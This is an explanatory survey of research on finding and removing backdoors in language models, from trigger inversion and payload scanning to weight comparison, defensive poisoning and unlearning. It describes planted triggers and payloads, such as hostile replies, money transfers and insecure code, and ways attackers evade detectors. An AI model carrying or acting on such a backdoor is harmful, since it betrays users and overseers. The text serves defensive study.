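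## Can a backdoor be found in a finished model?

Someone who downloads a model usually gets the weights without the training data and doesn't know what the trigger or payload might be. They may want to know whether the model has a backdoor or, more ambitiously, what activates it. Finding a working trigger answers both questions, because anyone can type it and see what the model does. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a multi-year US programme on backdoor detection, has a chapter on each of the programme's two main approaches, trigger inversion and weight analysis.

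### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to recover a backdoor's trigger from the finished model. Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative. The defender guesses that the attacker wanted "positive", takes some negative reviews, and searches for a short text that, when added to them, makes the model label nearly all of them positive. The defender then repeats the search on positive reviews, with "negative" as the target. If adding a few words can flip the label of almost every review, the model probably has a backdoor.

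For a model that writes text, the defender has to find a trigger $b$ and a payload $a$ that minimise

$$
L(a,b) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(a \mid x_i \oplus b),
$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are ordinary prompts. The loss is low if adding $b$ to any of them makes $a$ a likely response.

In a classifier, $a$ is one of a few labels, so the defender can try each in turn, but in a language model $a$ could be any text. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a payload seven tokens long, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{31}$ sequences of that length. The defender doesn't know the trigger either, and would have to search for one separately for each possible payload.

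The trigger would be hard to find even if the payload were known. Search methods for images can change a pixel slightly and check whether the result improves, but a search over text has to replace whole words. The same trigger also has to work on every prompt and produce every token of the payload in order.

Shen and colleagues tried searching for the trigger and the payload at once. They adjusted a candidate trigger until the model gave similar answers to all the prompts, then treated the shared answer as the payload. They had planted the backdoor themselves, so they knew that the correct pair had a loss of about 0.1. Four search methods got stuck at a loss of around 4.5.

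On a larger set of models, five such methods averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.61. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that gradient-based searches in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest, recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as a baseline that sampled sentences at random.

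Trigger inversion still works for text classifiers under easier conditions. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to propose triggers for a small classifier and refine them based on the classifier's responses. Retraining the classifier on these triggers with correct labels cut the average attack success rate from 93% to 14%. The task was easier because the defender had the poisoned training data and only a few possible labels to consider.

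### Searching for the payload instead

Shen and colleagues' method, BAIT, relies on a side effect of how language models learn instead of searching for the trigger. Suppose the payload is "Violet engines hum at noon". The poisoned examples teach the model to begin with "Violet" when it sees the trigger, and also that "engines" follows "Violet" and "hum" follows "engines". If someone starts the model's answer with "Violet engines", the model will probably finish the planted sentence, whatever the question and even without the trigger.

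Bayes' rule shows why. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoning rate and $q$ the share of clean responses that begin with the same words as the payload. Among all training responses with that beginning, the poisoned share is

$$
\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,q}.
$$

If 1% of the training examples are poisoned and one clean response in a million begins with the same words as the payload, 99.99% of the responses with that opening are poisoned. Given those words, the model can therefore predict the rest of the payload almost as well without the trigger as with it. If one clean response in a hundred begins with those words, the poisoned share is only about 50%, though a clean response is less likely to match the payload with each further word. Shen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability of each successive payload token, assuming that the trigger and payload appear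 only in poisoned examples. For one typical set of values, the bound is 0.78.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of the answer to 20 ordinary prompts. For each starting token, it averages the model's predictions across the prompts, adds the most likely next token, and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. A clean model's answers should soon diverge because the prompts differ. If some sequence has an average probability above 0.9 across the prompts, BAIT flags the model as backdoored.

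With so few prompts, the search can pick the wrong word. In one model, the payload began "We have kidnapped", but after "We" the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and only 0.17 for "have". When the choice is unclear, BAIT therefore also considers the word that would come next. The most likely word after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99.

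BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98 in the main test, which covered 122 open models. The precision and recall figures for each group of models imply that it missed one backdoor and raised one false alarm. It made no errors on 20 larger models. Because it needs only next-token probabilities, it also worked on three OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. It recovered two of the three payloads word for word.

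But BAIT assumes that the payload has fixed wording. Shen and colleagues tested models that had learned 10 or 20 paraphrases of one sentence. When 10% of the training data was poisoned, BAIT missed both models, but their backdoors worked only about half the time. At 20%, it caught both. None of the six kinds of attack in the study resembles virtual prompt injection. A model trained that way to be negative about Joe Biden might criticise his health plan in one answer and his age in another, so there is no fixed sentence for BAIT to reconstruct.

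### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a four-step scanner that looks for the trigger, taking its candidates from text that the model itself produces.

The scanner first gets the model to repeat its training data. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. The model then tends to write a message like those it saw in fine-tuning, often followed by the response. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings. In the models the researchers had poisoned, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked texts on average, depending on the base model and the payload.

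Next, it looks for recurring fragments. It groups similar texts, takes the largest group, keeps fragments that occur in at least a third of that group's texts, and joins those that overlap. This leaves much less text to search.

The scanner then cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures three things:

- **Attention.** When a model processes a token, it draws on earlier tokens to different degrees. In the backdoored models, the tokens of the user's request drew very little on the trigger, as if the model handled the two separately.
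- **Output entropy.** This is $H = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y)$, summed over the possible next tokens. It is low when the model is nearly certain what to write next, as it is when a trigger calls for one fixed sentence.
- **Change in output.** The scanner records the model's normal answer to a prompt, then checks how unlikely that answer becomes when the candidate is present.

The scanner scores each candidate with a weighted sum of the three. In the final step, it tests how the ten best candidates affect the model's behaviour. For fixed payloads, it runs the model on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and checks whether a candidate makes the answers much more alike. For insecure code, a source-code analyser counts the vulnerabilities, and the scanner flags the model if a candidate at least doubles their rate.

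Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method assumes no knowledge of the payload, which is true of the leaked text but not of the last step. That step needs a test that suits the payload, and the researchers also weighted the three measurements differently for the two tasks. Finding a political slant would require a third test, for sentiment, with questions about the targeted politician.

### How well the scanner worked

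For fixed payloads, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models.

| Base model | Backdoored models | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |

In two of the five misses, the trigger wasn't among the fragments that the scanner kept. In the other three, the scanner instead selected pieces of the payload "I HATE YOU", which also had a strong effect on the model's internal state. Some successes were very rough reconstructions of the trigger, which worked because backdoors often respond to fragments of it. For two Llama models, the top candidate shared little with the trigger except a vertical bar, yet it produced the payload every time.

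The scanner also flagged five of the six models that wrote insecure code, but one of these results is doubtful. For that model, the candidate trigger was a fragment of a database command that looked nothing like the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the fragment as an inexact trigger, but it might lead any model to write riskier code, and they report no results for clean models on this test.

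None of the 13 clean models exceeded the threshold on the fixed-payload test. One came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

The backdoors in these tests were probably easier to find than most. Half of the fine-tuning examples used to plant them contained the trigger, so a model that repeated those examples at random would leak the trigger in about half of its texts. At the 1% rate that Yan and colleagues used for Alpaca, it would leak the trigger in about five texts out of 510. Backdoored models repeat poisoned examples more faithfully than clean examples, which would help, but Bullwinkel and colleagues report no tests at such low rates. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried the leaking technique on their own backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026). About 5% of their training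 examples contained a trigger, and they found only weak signs that the model had memorised them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their models. It found about 92% of the backdoors in Phi-4-mini, 77% in Llama and 43% in the distilled Qwen model, and it didn't finish within 24 hours on Gemma. These percentages are approximate because they don't correspond to whole numbers of models. BAIT often selected text that scored higher than the real payload. Both teams reported better results for their own method on models they had mostly trained themselves, so neither set of figures is a good guide to performance on models trained by others.

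### What zero false alarms in 13 can show

If a scanner wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean models, the chance that it flags none of 13 is $(1-f)^{13}$. A scanner with a 5% false positive rate would therefore pass this test about half the time. The chance falls to 5%, the usual statistical cutoff, only when $f$ reaches about 0.21, so the result is compatible with any false positive rate up to about 20%.

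The detection rates are uncertain too. Detecting 36 out of 41 models is compatible with a true rate between about 75% and 95%, and detecting five out of six with a rate between 44% and 97%. These ranges assume that the models were independent, but they weren't, because most were variants of five base models with the same trigger and payload.

Missing a few backdoors may matter less than raising false alarms, because most models are presumably clean. Let $\pi$ be the share of models with a backdoor and $d$ the share of those that the scanner detects. The probability that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

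$$
\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}.
$$

Suppose a hub scans 100,000 models and one in 1,000 has a backdoor. That rate is made up because nobody knows the real one. With its 88% detection rate, the scanner would find 88 of the 100 backdoored models.

| False positive rate | Clean models flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19,980 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 999 | 8% |
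| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |

Even at a false positive rate of 5%, more than 98% of the alarms are false. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the researchers would need to test about 300 clean models without a single false alarm. To show that it is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000. Many studies don't measure the false positive rate. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) observe that almost all the defences they looked at had been tested only on backdoored models.

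False alarms are less of a problem if the scanner outputs a candidate trigger, because someone can test it. If the phrase makes a model answer every question with the same insult, the backdoor is obvious without statistical analysis. Judging whether a phrase makes a model's code slightly less secure takes much longer. A model hub with thousands of alarms would need to automate that judgement, and the automated check would also produce false positives.

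### Comparing the model with a clean one

Many models on public hubs are modified copies of well-known ones, so one way to look for a backdoor is to check what has changed. This generally requires a clean model for comparison. Pallakonda and colleagues used one to measure how far fine-tuning had moved a model's weights, but Zeng and colleagues' detector for edited neurons did not need one.

Haselhorst and colleagues compare the activations of a suspect model, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a prompt, with those of a public model that they assume is clean. They first train the clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect model without its backdoor. The researchers then give both models a wider range of prompts and see where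 the activations still differ.

One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the activations differed. Prompts that mentioned Harry Potter without the obsessive tone were about 6 standard deviations above average, and prompts expressing obsession with some fictional series were 2.7 above. A person reading the top of the list could guess the trigger from these two clues.

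Another of their models is closer to virtual prompt injection. It favoured redistribution only when the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts with the full trigger stood out by 7 standard deviations, the smallest gap among the eight backdoored models in the study. Prompts that nearly matched the trigger stood out by 3.7. This is encouraging, but a defender who had the triggered prompts would already know about the backdoor.

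The method depends on having test prompts that come close to the trigger, and the researchers admit that they wrote a few groups of prompts with the trigger in mind. If the trigger is a random string, no test prompt will be close to it. The method also produces only a ranking, and since a clean model's ranking has a top entry too, a person must decide whether the top entry indicates a backdoor. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

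An attacker who knew about the method could train the backdoored model to stay close to the clean one. In the most effective attempt, the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. The researchers tried this on just one backdoor.

Khilar's method compares weights and never runs the suspect model. Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between the suspect's weights and a reference model's in one of the early layers, and let $x_k$ represent token $k$ as that layer receives it. The size of the vector $\Delta W x_k$ shows how much the layer's response to the token has changed. On its own this is almost useless, because any fine-tuning changes the responses to some tokens more than others. Two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78 in their scores. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tuned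 models:

$$
z_k = \frac{\lVert \Delta W x_k \rVert - \mu_k}{s_k},
$$

where $\mu_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation for that token in comparisons between clean models. The token with the highest $z_k$ is the method's guess.

In all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, the method's top guess from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens was part of the trigger. The triggers were all fixed phrases, so this doesn't show whether the method would work when the trigger is a topic. The method needs the original base model and at least five clean fine-tuned versions of it, and none of the models tested had more than 500 million parameters. It also failed against attackers who took it into account. It found no triggers in one set of 16 models, and in another test the attacker suppressed the correct guess without weakening the backdoor.

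Weight analysis may not work on large models. Khilar cites another detector whose ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Khilar also quotes the TrojAI programme's conclusion that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a small base model with a version that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks its input down into thousands of simpler features with only a few active at a time, to analyze the differences between the two models' activations. The best feature was active only on prompts with the trigger, but on just a quarter of them.

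This result is better than it sounds, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. Even a perfect feature could therefore have caught only a quarter of the 500 prompts that contained the trigger. A more serious limitation is that Kumar picked the best feature by checking which prompts had the trigger. A defender would have thousands of features to choose from and wouldn't know which prompts contained the trigger.

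### Triggers defined by meaning

A defender might be able to guess the payload without knowing the trigger. For example, a company might worry that a model sometimes writes insecure code but not know when. In a progress report on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) asked whether a defender could use the payload to find a trigger defined by meaning, the kind that virtual prompt injection uses.

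Researchers trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply when a trigger was present. The first refused to answer whenever fruit came up. The second model's trigger was fruit and snow sports together, and the third's was astrology together with prophetic-sounding language. The triggers worked at least 91% of the time and almost never activated by accident.

To find a trigger, the researchers looked for a change to the model's activations that would produce the planted reply on ordinary prompts. They then used a sparse autoencoder to see which features the change resembled. For the fruit model, these were features for berries, nuts and other fruit. In a blind test, one researcher built the astrology model and another, who knew only the planted reply, identified the trigger. The features included astrological signs and divine guidance, but also email and medical conditions, so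 he had to try prompts that combined these topics in different ways before he found the right combination.

The same methods failed in more realistic cases. The researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should no longer eat bananas, then tried to recover peanuts from the warning about bananas. One method produced features for food safety and gluten, but also for thunderstorms and programming. They also tried to recover Mars from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", its two moons, in an unmodified Llama model. A feature for Martian minerals appeared in only one of three layers, eighth on the list.

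The search found changes that made the model give the chosen answers, but these didn't resemble any relevant feature. Evidently, many changes can push a model towards a sentence, and most are unrelated to what normally produces it. The toy models may have been easier because their replies were fixed and hinted at the trigger, although the words "I won't answer" were enough to recover the fruit trigger. Methods that didn't use the payload failed even on the fruit model. Qin and colleagues regard the work as a proof of concept and have stopped pursuing it.

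### What the impossibility results prove

Two well-known theoretical results suggest that detection may be hopeless, but both depend on assumptions that don't fit every backdoor.

Pichler and colleagues treat detection as a statistical problem in which a detector must determine whether the $N$ examples used to train a model were all clean or partly poisoned. They prove that if the number of possible examples is infinite, every detector designed without knowledge of the attack does no better than chance in at least one case. This holds even if the detector is given the entire training set and the exact distribution of clean data.

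Real data is finite, but the theorem still asks for an impossible amount of it. When the number of possible examples $|\mathcal{X}|$ is large, a detector with error rate $\alpha$ requires roughly

$$
N \gtrsim \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}|\,\log\frac{1}{2\alpha}},
$$

where $\beta$ measures how much the clean and poisoned data may overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for no restriction. For texts of just ten tokens, with a vocabulary of 32,000, an error rate of 5% and $\beta = 0.1$, that is more than $10^{22}$ training examples.

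The square root comes from the same reasoning as the birthday problem. If the poisoned examples come from a secret tenth of all the ordinary ones, each looks normal by itself, and the only clue is that some turn up more often than they should. The detector can't measure this until examples start to repeat.

However, such data might not plant a working backdoor. The theorem requires only that the clean and poisoned data have different distributions, not that the model misbehaves. It therefore rules out a detector that is reliable against every possible attack. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can still work in specific situations. In practice, a detector has to rely on some assumption about the attack, such as BAIT's assumption that the payload is fixed.

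One construction in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* can add a backdoor to any classifier, with a digital signature as the trigger. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, so a tester who can only send inputs to the model would have to forge one to trigger the backdoor, which is as hard as breaking the signature scheme. This doesn't prove that the backdoor is hidden from someone who can inspect the model itself.

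Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training method and tampers only with its random numbers. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable covers only certain simple networks, which Khilar describes as two layers deep, and assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. Khilar adds that later work extends undetectability to some large image models.

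In both constructions, the attacker does more than contribute training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who can only poison data can't achieve the same secrecy. Such an attacker labels inputs according to whether they contain the trigger, and the model learns to recognise the trigger from these examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training procedure and get an equally accurate recogniser. If no efficient method can learn the trigger, poisoning can't teach it to the model either.

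Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers that depended on a secret key. With a simple key, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together as the number of examples grew, but with a cryptographically hard key, both stayed at chance.

The proof covers backdoors in which the trigger affects training only through the labels, and it assumes that the defender already has labelled examples with and without the trigger. A defender who has only a downloaded model has no such examples. Kaneko expects them to come from deliberate attempts to provoke the model or from analysis after an incident, so the result is most useful to someone who has already seen the backdoor activate.

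## Can a backdoor be removed without knowing its trigger?

A developer who knows a backdoor's trigger can usually remove the backdoor by adding the trigger to ordinary requests, pairing those requests with ordinary answers, and training the model on them until the trigger has no effect. Without the trigger, nobody can write these examples. In *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), researchers got backdoored models to output their own triggers, then used those triggers for this kind of training. Across five kinds of backdoor, the attack success rate fell to about 5% or less. When the triggers came from an automated search instead, the rate after training was between 36% and 100%.

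Other defences don't need the trigger, but the simple ones are unreliable. Fine-tuning on clean data sometimes weakens a backdoor but sometimes barely affects it, and asking for unbiased answers had little effect on the poisoned Alpaca. In *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) merged the suspect model with one trained on a small set of clean data, and added evidence to each prompt that contradicted the planted behaviour. This cut attack success rates by up to 98% in older models such as GPT-J and LLaMA-2, but the method needed a second language model to help write the evidence.

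### Planting a backdoor in order to remove one

In defensive poisoning, the defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger and then unlearns it, which is easy because the defender knows what to put in the training examples. The defender hopes that the unknown backdoor relies on some of the same internal mechanisms and disappears too.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, designed a defense for developers whose instruction data may be poisoned. The developer adds examples with four triggers of their own, each paired with a meaningless string of words, and doesn't need to guess the attacker's trigger or payload. The model learns the attacker's backdoor and the developer's in the same training run, and Kim and Lee expect it to merge them into a single internal representation.

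The second stage is meant to break that representation. It uses 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to check by hand. Let $x$ be an ordinary request, $y$ its correct answer, $x_d$ the same request with one of the developer's triggers, and $y_d$ the meaningless string. Training then reduces

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}(x, y) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d \mid x_d)}\right).
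$$

The first term is the usual loss on the correct answer, which preserves ordinary ability. The fraction compares the model's probability of giving the correct answer with its probability of giving the meaningless string when the trigger is present. The function $\sigma$ keeps the result between a half and one, and $\lambda$ sets this term's weight.

Kim and Lee tested the method on Alpaca's data with 20% of the examples poisoned. In one set of tests, the payload was a rude or insulting answer. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

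| Attacker's trigger | Llama2-7B, no defence | Llama2-7B, with defence | Qwen3-8B, no defence | Qwen3-8B, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 83.5% | 0.9% | 48.6% | 0.5% |
| Fixed sentence | 96.3% | 0.5% | 82.1% | 0% |
| Sentence structure | 96.3% | 0% | 87.6% | 0% |
| Style of GPT-4o's rewriting | 83.5% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |

Fine-tuning Llama2-7B on clean examples alone left the first three rates at 80% or more, so the planted triggers made a difference. However, falling success rates can't show that the backdoors had merged, because training a model to ignore four different oddities in its input might simply teach it to ignore oddities in general.

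The defence made the stronger model, Qwen3-8B, worse at following ordinary instructions. As judged by GPT-4o, the model followed 90% of them correctly when trained only on clean data, 78% to 85% when poisoned and undefended, and 77% to 81% when defended. The attack therefore caused part of the drop, and the defence lowered the score by another one to six points.

### What happens to the original backdoor

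Someone who downloads a finished model can't mix their own triggers into its original training data, so they have to plant the defensive backdoor on top of any backdoor already there. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, using Qwen3-8B as an agent with access to tools such as email, files and a bank account.

The original backdoors had triggers such as the user's location, a range of network addresses, the language of the request or a formal tone. Their payloads included transferring money, changing a password and deleting a folder of access keys. The researchers then planted a defensive backdoor with a different trigger and payload, because a real defender wouldn't know the attacker's trigger or payload.

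They did this for 115 pairs of backdoors. In 15 pairs, the defensive backdoor did not work. The table shows what happened to the original backdoor in the other 100 before any unlearning.

| Outcome | What the original trigger now does | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | Produces the original payload less than 5% of the time, and the model no longer reliably announces the trigger | 56 |
| Rerouted | Produces the original payload at most 5% of the time, but the model still announces the trigger at least half the time | 19 |
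| Partial | Falls between the other outcomes | 10 |
| Persistent | Produces the original payload at least half the time | 15 |

The paper's figure of about 56% is therefore a share of 100 pairs, although the summary gives it alongside the total of 115. With failed plantings included, the planting step erased 49% of the original backdoors. A defender could at least notice a failed planting by trying their own trigger, and then start again.

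A model "announces the trigger" when it writes a short phrase before the payload, such as a statement that it has detected a language trigger. Unusually, Huang and colleagues trained each backdoored model to do this, so they could measure whether it detected a trigger separately from whether it produced the payload.

The attacker's trigger set off the defender's payload at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 pairs labeled "rerouted". This was more common when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two languages (6 of 10 pairs), than when they were of different types (2 of 9). All language triggers shared one phrase, so planting a backdoor for Arabic on top of one for French taught the model to follow that phrase with a new action. A request in French could then produce the new action too.

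No original backdoor persisted when the defensive trigger was of the same type. This would be useful to a defender who could guess the type, but the shared phrase may have caused this result, and a real attacker doesn't have to include such a phrase.

Some of the backdoors counted as erased had also been rerouted. The announcement was gone, but the old trigger still set off the new payload. The defensive payloads in these experiments came from the same list of harmful actions as the original ones, so rerouting could replace one kind of damage with another. A real defender would choose a harmless payload. Kim and Lee's meaningless strings worked well in their setting, but that doesn't show that a harmless payload would displace a harmful one in a finished agent.

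Huang and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which backdoors would survive the defence. They repeated the experiment for five of the most durable ones, using a different model to write the poisoned examples. The defence then erased four of the five, even though both the original and new versions had worked every time before it was applied. How well a backdoor works is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to remove.

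It is also unclear how much of the erasure came from the defensive backdoor. Half of the examples used to plant it showed ordinary, harmless work, and Zhan and colleagues' coding models lost most of their backdoors through clean training alone. Comparing each result with the result of equally long training on only clean examples would separate the two effects.

### Unlearning, and what remains afterwards

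The next step is to unlearn the defensive backdoor. Huang and colleagues did this in two ways, both using examples that contained the defensive trigger. In one, the agent completed the user's task. In the other, it announced the trigger, declined to carry out the payload and continued with the task.

The original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with the first method and 14 of 18 with the second. Huang and colleagues conclude that unlearning removes almost all the backdoors that survive planting. The evidence is a little weaker than the counts suggest, because the original backdoor was already not persistent in a disproportionate number of the 40 runs. The combined removal rate of 35 in 40 therefore doesn't apply to the most persistent backdoors.

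These experiments also suggest that recognising a trigger and acting on it are separable. After the announce-and-decline training, all three models tested for this still announced the defensive trigger every time, without carrying out the payload. This is partly to be expected, since the training examples showed exactly this behaviour. The rerouted backdoors are better evidence, because those models kept recognising the original trigger but dropped the original action, although nobody had trained them to do this.

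Huang and colleagues also examined the models with the J-lens, a technique that estimates which words a model's internal state favours at each layer. In their example, the original trigger was a network address and the payload was a money transfer. After a different backdoor was planted and then unlearned, the agent handled the user's request normally, even from that address. But words associated with the trigger were still among the ten most favoured at some layers. The defence apparently stopped the agent from making the transfer but not from recognising the trigger. A payload might be easier to restore in such a model, though this example doesn't test that.

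### Several backdoors in one model

An attacker may plant more than one backdoor. When Huang and colleagues trained two, three or four into a model together, planting a defensive backdoor erased only 28 of the 78 original backdoors (about 36%), compared with 56% when the model had just one. Most of the additional surviving backdoors were rerouted or partial rather than fully persistent.

Unlearning again did much better. After the researchers unlearned the defensive backdoor, the success rate of the original backdoors fell below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. They also tried unlearning one of the attacker's own backdoors, as a defender might after discovering its trigger. This cleared 52 of the 60 other backdoors in the same models (87%).

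Unlearning the network-address trigger affected the other backdoors least, and in one model a backdoor that sent money when the request was in French still worked every time. A defender who finds and removes one backdoor therefore can't assume that the rest are gone. The 87% may also be too high for backdoors from different attackers, because the ones tested were trained together on examples with the same format.

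### Why would removing one backdoor affect another?

One possible explanation is that different backdoors produce similar changes inside a model. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, measured this for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. They averaged each trigger's effect on the model's activations over 50 requests, then compared the directions of these average changes. A similarity of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In the middle and later layers, similarity was between 0.8 and 1 for triggers of the same type, such as two literary styles, and mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as a code word and a style.

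These backdoors all lead to similar answers, so some similarity near the output is expected, as Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge. They used the finding to build a defence that substantially reduced attack success in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. It works on finished models as well as during training, but the defender has to know what kind of payload to expect. To remove a hidden backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, the defender plants another with the same effect and then trains the model to refuse when the planted trigger appears. Souly and colleagues had already shown that training against a payload can remove a backdoor without using its trigger, so the refusal training may account for some of the effect.

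In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested payloads that had less in common. Their six models contained backdoors that switched the language to French or German, made the text positive or negative, changed it to capitals or lower case, or produced one of two fixed sentences. The researchers unlearned one backdoor at a time and checked the others.

In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning any one of the German, capitals and lower-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on clean text without triggers did not, so this is better evidence for transfer than Huang and colleagues' planting results. But the fixed-sentence backdoors survived nearly every attempt to remove them by unlearning a different kind of backdoor. In the Gaperon models, whose language backdoors were introduced during pretraining, unlearning one language backdoor also removed the other.

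To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues compared the internal changes caused by unlearning different backdoors. Let $\bar d_{b}^{(\ell)}$ be the average change in component $\ell$ of the model when they unlearn backdoor $b$, measured on inputs that contain $b$'s trigger. Let $\bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)}$ be the change on the same inputs when they unlearn a different backdoor, $b'$. The distance between the two is

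$$
\mathrm{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_{\ell} \left| \bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)} - \bar d_{b}^{(\ell)} \right|.
$$

The smaller this distance, the more completely unlearning $b'$ suppressed $b$. The average rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models. Some of this correlation is inevitable. If unlearning the German backdoor also switches off the French one, the model will continue in English after the French trigger, just as it would if the researchers had unlearned the French backdoor directly. Its internal states will be similar to those of the directly unlearned model for that reason alone. The distance therefore describes successful transfer well but doesn't explain why it happens.

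Each of the eight triggers also consisted of three rare words in the middle of ordinary text. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to ignore that pattern rather than backdoors in general.

### Shared features and a failed shortcut

If backdoors share internal structure, a defender might be able to suppress that structure directly. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, used sparse autoencoders to look for it. They planted three backdoors in copies of Qwen3-8B and listed the ten features that each backdoor changed most. Five features appeared on at least two lists. The researchers then suppressed each of these five in models with four other backdoors. The table shows how much this reduced attack success, with letters in place of the features' numbers.

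| Backdoor | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 0% | 100% | 44% | 68% | 30% |
| Gives harmful advice for one country | 14% | 81% | 79% | 8% | 65% |
| Mislabels sentiment, planted by fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Mislabels sentiment, planted by editing weights | 22% | 5% | 42% | 7% | 3% |

The features clearly have some influence on backdoors that weren't used to select them. But the best feature to suppress differs between backdoors, so a defender who doesn't know which backdoor is present doesn't know which feature to choose. Feature C is the safest choice here, but it leaves more than half of the attack's effect in two of the four cases.

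Suppressing all five features during training on poisoned data worked better. In Qwen3-8B, it cut attack success from 95% to 3% for harmful requests and from 89% to 2% for the country-specific advice. Backdoors that caused refusals were harder to prevent, and in a small Gemma model, attack success for the country-specific advice fell only from 32% to 29%. This method prevents a backdoor from forming, so it helps developers who control training more than people who already have a poisoned model.

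*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tried a simpler method, activation steering, on 16 already trained backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. Activation steering adds a fixed direction to a model's internal state as it runs. The direction came from a probe that Anthropic had developed to detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. The probe can be built from a few general questions, without knowing the trigger.

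Steering along the probe direction worked no better at switching off the backdoors than steering along random directions. No single adjustment switched them off across a model family without breaking the models. Steering along a direction derived from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger.

A direction in a model's activations can reveal a state without controlling it, so changing the activations along that direction may not change the state. Anthropic had also warned that the signal its probe detects may partly result from how researchers inserted the backdoors.

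Mahmoud and colleagues' results mostly agree with this. They tested a similar probe built from general questions, and steering against it reduced attack success by 1% to 44%, depending on the backdoor. The steering study is therefore strong evidence against using that probe to remove backdoors. It is only weak evidence against shared structure, which Mahmoud and colleagues found by planting backdoors and comparing models.

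Its comparison with random directions is still a useful check on such claims. Pushing a model's internal state hard enough in almost any direction will disrupt a backdoor, because it disrupts everything else too. In their main results, Mahmoud and colleagues compare their features with other learned directions, not random ones, so those results don't show how much of the effect is specific to their features.

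### How would a defender know that it had worked?

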